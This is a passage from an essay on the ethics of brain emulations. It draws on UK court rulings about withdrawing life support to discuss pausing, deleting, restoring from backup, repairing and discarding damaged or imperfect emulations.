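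The new diagnosis made a large legal difference because, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Court refuses family’s “right to die”* (2011), Baker said that the balance favours withdrawal in every vegetative case but depends on the facts in minimally conscious ones. Mental Health Law Online's *Re M; W v M [2011] EWHC 2443 (COP)* lists the factors he weighed, including the preservation of life, M's past wishes, her pain, her enjoyment of life, her prospects, her dignity and her family's feelings.

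A rehabilitation expert could identify nothing that gave M pleasure, but her carers described her life much more positively. 39 Essex Chambers' *W v M* mentions that she apparently enjoyed music and massage. Baker accepted that she had pain, but found that she also had some positive experiences and that a programme of stimulation could give her more. He gave little weight to what she had said before her illness, because her remarks were informal and didn't address the question before him. He refused the application, though an existing do-not-resuscitate order stayed in place.

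Five years later, the same court reached the opposite result for Paul Briggs, a police officer who had a brain injury from a traffic accident. His wife asked the court to end his artificial nutrition and hydration. His consultant thought this would be unethical, and both she and an independent expert recommended six months of specialist rehabilitation first. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway, the hospital trust's lawyer said Briggs shouldn't lose a future in which he might become content.

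In *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another*, the judge, Charles (2016), accepted that Briggs's life had value and that he might become more aware. But even in the best case, Briggs would depend on others for all his physical care. Though Briggs, like M, had made no binding advance decision, Charles was sure that he would have refused further treatment, and treated this as decisive. Charles relied on a Supreme Court ruling, made after M's case, that the law should try to do for patients what they could do for themselves if they had capacity. He added that past wishes don't always settle what is best for a patient.

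The facts differed too, so we can't be certain that M's case would have ended differently under Charles's approach. But the two judgments suggest that a person's earlier values can outweigh the chance of a happier future, and that much depends on whether the court thinks it knows what the person would have wanted.

Charles's approach can apply to an emulation only if someone's earlier wishes count as the emulation's own. If the emulation worked well for years before it deteriorated, the wishes it had then could carry as much weight as Briggs's. If it never worked well, the only earlier wishes are those of the scanned person, who may be a different person. The case would then be more like M's, but without the remarks she made to her family, and the decision would depend on the emulation's pain, its pleasures and what its operators could do to improve its life.

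Even the basic legal question has a different effect for an emulation. Charles stressed that a court asks whether continued treatment is in the patient's interests, not whether it is in her interests to die. If treatment isn't in her interests, doctors may withdraw it even though she will die. Running an emulation is a kind of life support, so a court could ask whether it is in the emulation's interests to go on running. If it isn't, the operators can stop the emulation and keep its saved state. They would need a further reason to delete it.

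### How a prognosis can make itself true

Doctors often have to decide about life support before they know how well a patient will recover. Graham reports that an American task force considered a vegetative state permanent a year after a physical injury, or three months after the brain lost oxygen. M's case shows the danger of treating an early diagnosis as settled. If the court had heard the 2007 application on the basis of the original diagnosis, it would probably have allowed her to die.

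A pessimistic prognosis can also seem more accurate than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient not to recover, she dies, and her death looks like evidence that they were right. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients with a certain bad sign would recover if doctors treated them all for a year. Let r be this true recovery rate and w the share of patients from whom doctors withdraw treatment, without being able to tell who would have recovered. Then

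observed recovery rate = r × (1 − w)

Suppose 20 per cent of patients would recover if treatment continued, but doctors withdraw it from 80 per cent. The observed recovery rate is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A doctor who reads the records may conclude that the other 96 per cent were beyond help and withdraw treatment even more often. If the withdrawal rate rose to 95 per cent, only 1 per cent would recover. To avoid this error, researchers would have to look separately at patients whose treatment continued, and even these may have been the ones doctors already considered most promising.

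The discovery of CMD has made doctors less pessimistic. Hawkins cites a study in which patients with UWS who had CMD were over four times as likely as those without it to be able, a year later, to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. But about 60 per cent of patients with CMD don't regain even partial independence, so the finding justifies waiting for some patients but doesn't guarantee that any of them will recover.

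Emulation developers could make the same mistake much faster. If a team deleted every version that failed to respond within an hour, its records would contain no recoveries among those versions, even if some would have recovered given a week for their synapses to adjust. The team could instead keep the saved states and continue some of the runs later, which no hospital can do for a patient who has died.

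The team could also copy an unresponsive emulation and run the copy for a simulated month to see whether it improves. This would give a much more accurate prognosis than any patient gets. But the copy would be as likely to suffer as the original, and if it spent the month in pain, the team would have hurt one emulation to find out whether it was safe to run another. The copy therefore needs the same pain relief as the original, and the team should stop it early if its condition looks bad.

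### Whether pausing is treatment

A patient's brain deteriorates within minutes if its blood supply stops. An emulation could be paused for ten years and then resume from exactly the same state, provided somebody preserved the data and a computer that could run it. For the emulation, no time would have passed. Pausing differs from sleep, anaesthesia and coma, during which the brain continues to change.

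Pausing an emulation in pain would prevent further suffering only for as long as the pause lasted. If the operators restarted the emulation without changing it, the pain would resume where it had stopped. An emulation with ten more hours of pain ahead of it would still feel all ten, whether the operators ran them in one day or spread them over a year. Pausing is useful because it gives engineers time to find the cause.

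Pausing can also delay recovery. A minimally conscious patient may improve over months because her brain reorganises and therapists work with her. An emulation with plasticity could improve in the same way, but only while it was running. If it was comfortable and slowly getting better, pausing it would amount to withholding rehabilitation, even if pausing seemed cautious. The case for pausing is strongest when an emulation is or may be suffering and running it further is unlikely to help.

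Whether pausing harms a contented emulation depends largely on whether anyone will restart it. If the chance of a restart is 70 per cent, pausing carries a 30 per cent risk that the emulation will never experience anything again. This is comparable to a 30 per cent risk of death, and no hospital would impose that on a patient to free up a bed. Even if a restart is almost certain, a long pause could do harm. The emulation might wake to find that its son was an old man, or that nobody still used the language it spoke best. If it can decide for itself, the operators should ask it first, as doctors would ask a competent patient before giving an anaesthetic.

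The easiest mistake would be to pause an emulation in a difficult case and then forget about it. Storing an emulation costs much less than running it, so an operator could keep postponing a decision without admitting that the delay was itself a decision. It would help to set a review date and appoint an independent person to check whether repair had become possible.

If an emulation is suffering and nobody can repair it, the reasons for ending a patient's life support are reasons to pause it. Deleting it would prevent more suffering than pausing it only if somebody might restart it. That risk could be serious. Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that tortures emulations until somebody pays a ransom, and a thief might run a stolen copy. They also describe a suffering emulation that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. If the emulation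 has the capacity to decide and its wish is stable, its fear of being restarted seems a good reason to grant the request. An emulation without that capacity has given no such instruction, so operators should normally keep its saved state and guard it well.

### Backups and repairs

Suppose an emulation has worked well for a year and then becomes confused over a month. Its operators could restore a backup they made before the confusion began. The restored emulation would lose its memories of that month, which would be like taking a drug that cured dementia but erased the past month's memories. Most people would take such a drug, and the emulation could say in advance whether it would want to be restored.

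Restoring a backup becomes a worse option as the backup gets older. If an emulation had declined over ten years, but had also made friends and grown fond of a new garden in that time, restoring a backup from before the decline would erase those attachments. Its friends would meet someone who didn't know them. On a psychological view of survival, the earlier person would survive, but the later one, with her new attachments, would lose nearly everything that connected her to the restored emulation. It would be better to repair the later emulation, using the backup as a guide to which neural connections had changed.

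A better scan of the original brain raises a harder problem, because the damaged emulation may never have been in the state that the scan records. Suppose engineers find that the emulation lacks some connections involved in speech. If they add only those connections, the emulation keeps what it has learned and gains the ability to talk, so the repair looks like surgery. But if they delete it and start a new emulation from the better scan, the old one gains nothing. It may have spent a month in pain, and the new emulation's good life wouldn't compensate it for that, because somebody else would be living that life.

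Most repairs would fall between these cases. If engineers replaced the hippocampus one day, half the frontal cortex the next and most of the remaining connections by the end of the week, there might be no precise point at which the old emulation ceased to exist. They could reduce the risk of ending it by making small changes, running the emulation between them and checking that it kept its recent memories and preferences. They should also relieve its pain before they begin, because the repair may leave a different emulation to enjoy the benefit.

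A decision in a damaged emulation's best interests has to be about that emulation. The scanned person, if she is alive, may see it as a failed attempt at the healthy copy she wanted and prefer to start again. Her preference is no reason to replace the emulation, just as parents' wish for a healthier child gives doctors no reason to replace the one they have.

If an emulation has almost no memory and no attachments, it has little to lose by being replaced, and on some views little interest in its own survival. Even so, operators could pause it and run the improved version separately. This would give them a healthy emulation without destroying the damaged one, which they could restart if they later learned how to repair it. It would add to the number of what Sandberg called emulation "patients", but storing patients would cost much less than running them.

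### Discarding versions while tuning a model

Builders might produce a huge number of damaged emulations without thinking of any of them as patients. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as one of the field's key ethical issues.

A brain scan leaves many of the model's settings uncertain, so a search program might repeatedly choose values, run the model briefly and score its activity against recordings of the original brain. It would keep the best-scoring settings and discard the rest, and nobody would look at most of the versions. If the program ran 10,000 versions for two seconds each and all of them were in pain, they would experience more than five hours of pain in total. That is a worst case, since most early versions would probably produce disordered activity with little resemblance to that of any conscious brain.

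Later versions would be more worrying because they would be more like the original, and so more likely to have whatever experience such emulations can have. An almost correct emulation of an adult might also start with memories and plans, which a fertility clinic's discarded embryos lack. The last version before the successful one might remember the original's wedding and differ from the original only by a slight stammer. Under Levy and Savulescu's account, it would be a strong candidate for a right to life, while the thousands of failures before it would have almost no claim to one.

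A developer could answer that discarding this version loses nothing, because the next one will have the same memories without the stammer. That is fairly convincing if each version ran for two seconds and learned nothing, but much less so if the first spent a month talking to the team and came to look forward to those conversations. Keeping the runs short therefore limits both the suffering and what a version loses by being discarded.

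Developers should also change their method as the versions improve. They can begin by tuning separate parts of the model, with pain signals blocked, and keep larger assemblies in a sleep-like state where the tests allow it. Once a version could realistically be conscious, they should stop selecting among versions and start repairing the one they have. Ideally, someone outside the team would decide when to make this switch, because the team would save time and money by delaying it.

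Saving every version in full could be expensive. If a human brain has several hundred trillion synapses and each needs one byte, a single saved state would take up several hundred terabytes. But versions made from the same scan share most of their data. On a system that gives identical results each time, the team would need to keep only one copy of the scan, plus the software, settings, random numbers and inputs for each version. Anyone could then recreate a version exactly by running it again. That would put the version through its first two seconds again, so anyone doing it should have a good reason, such as knowing how to repair it.
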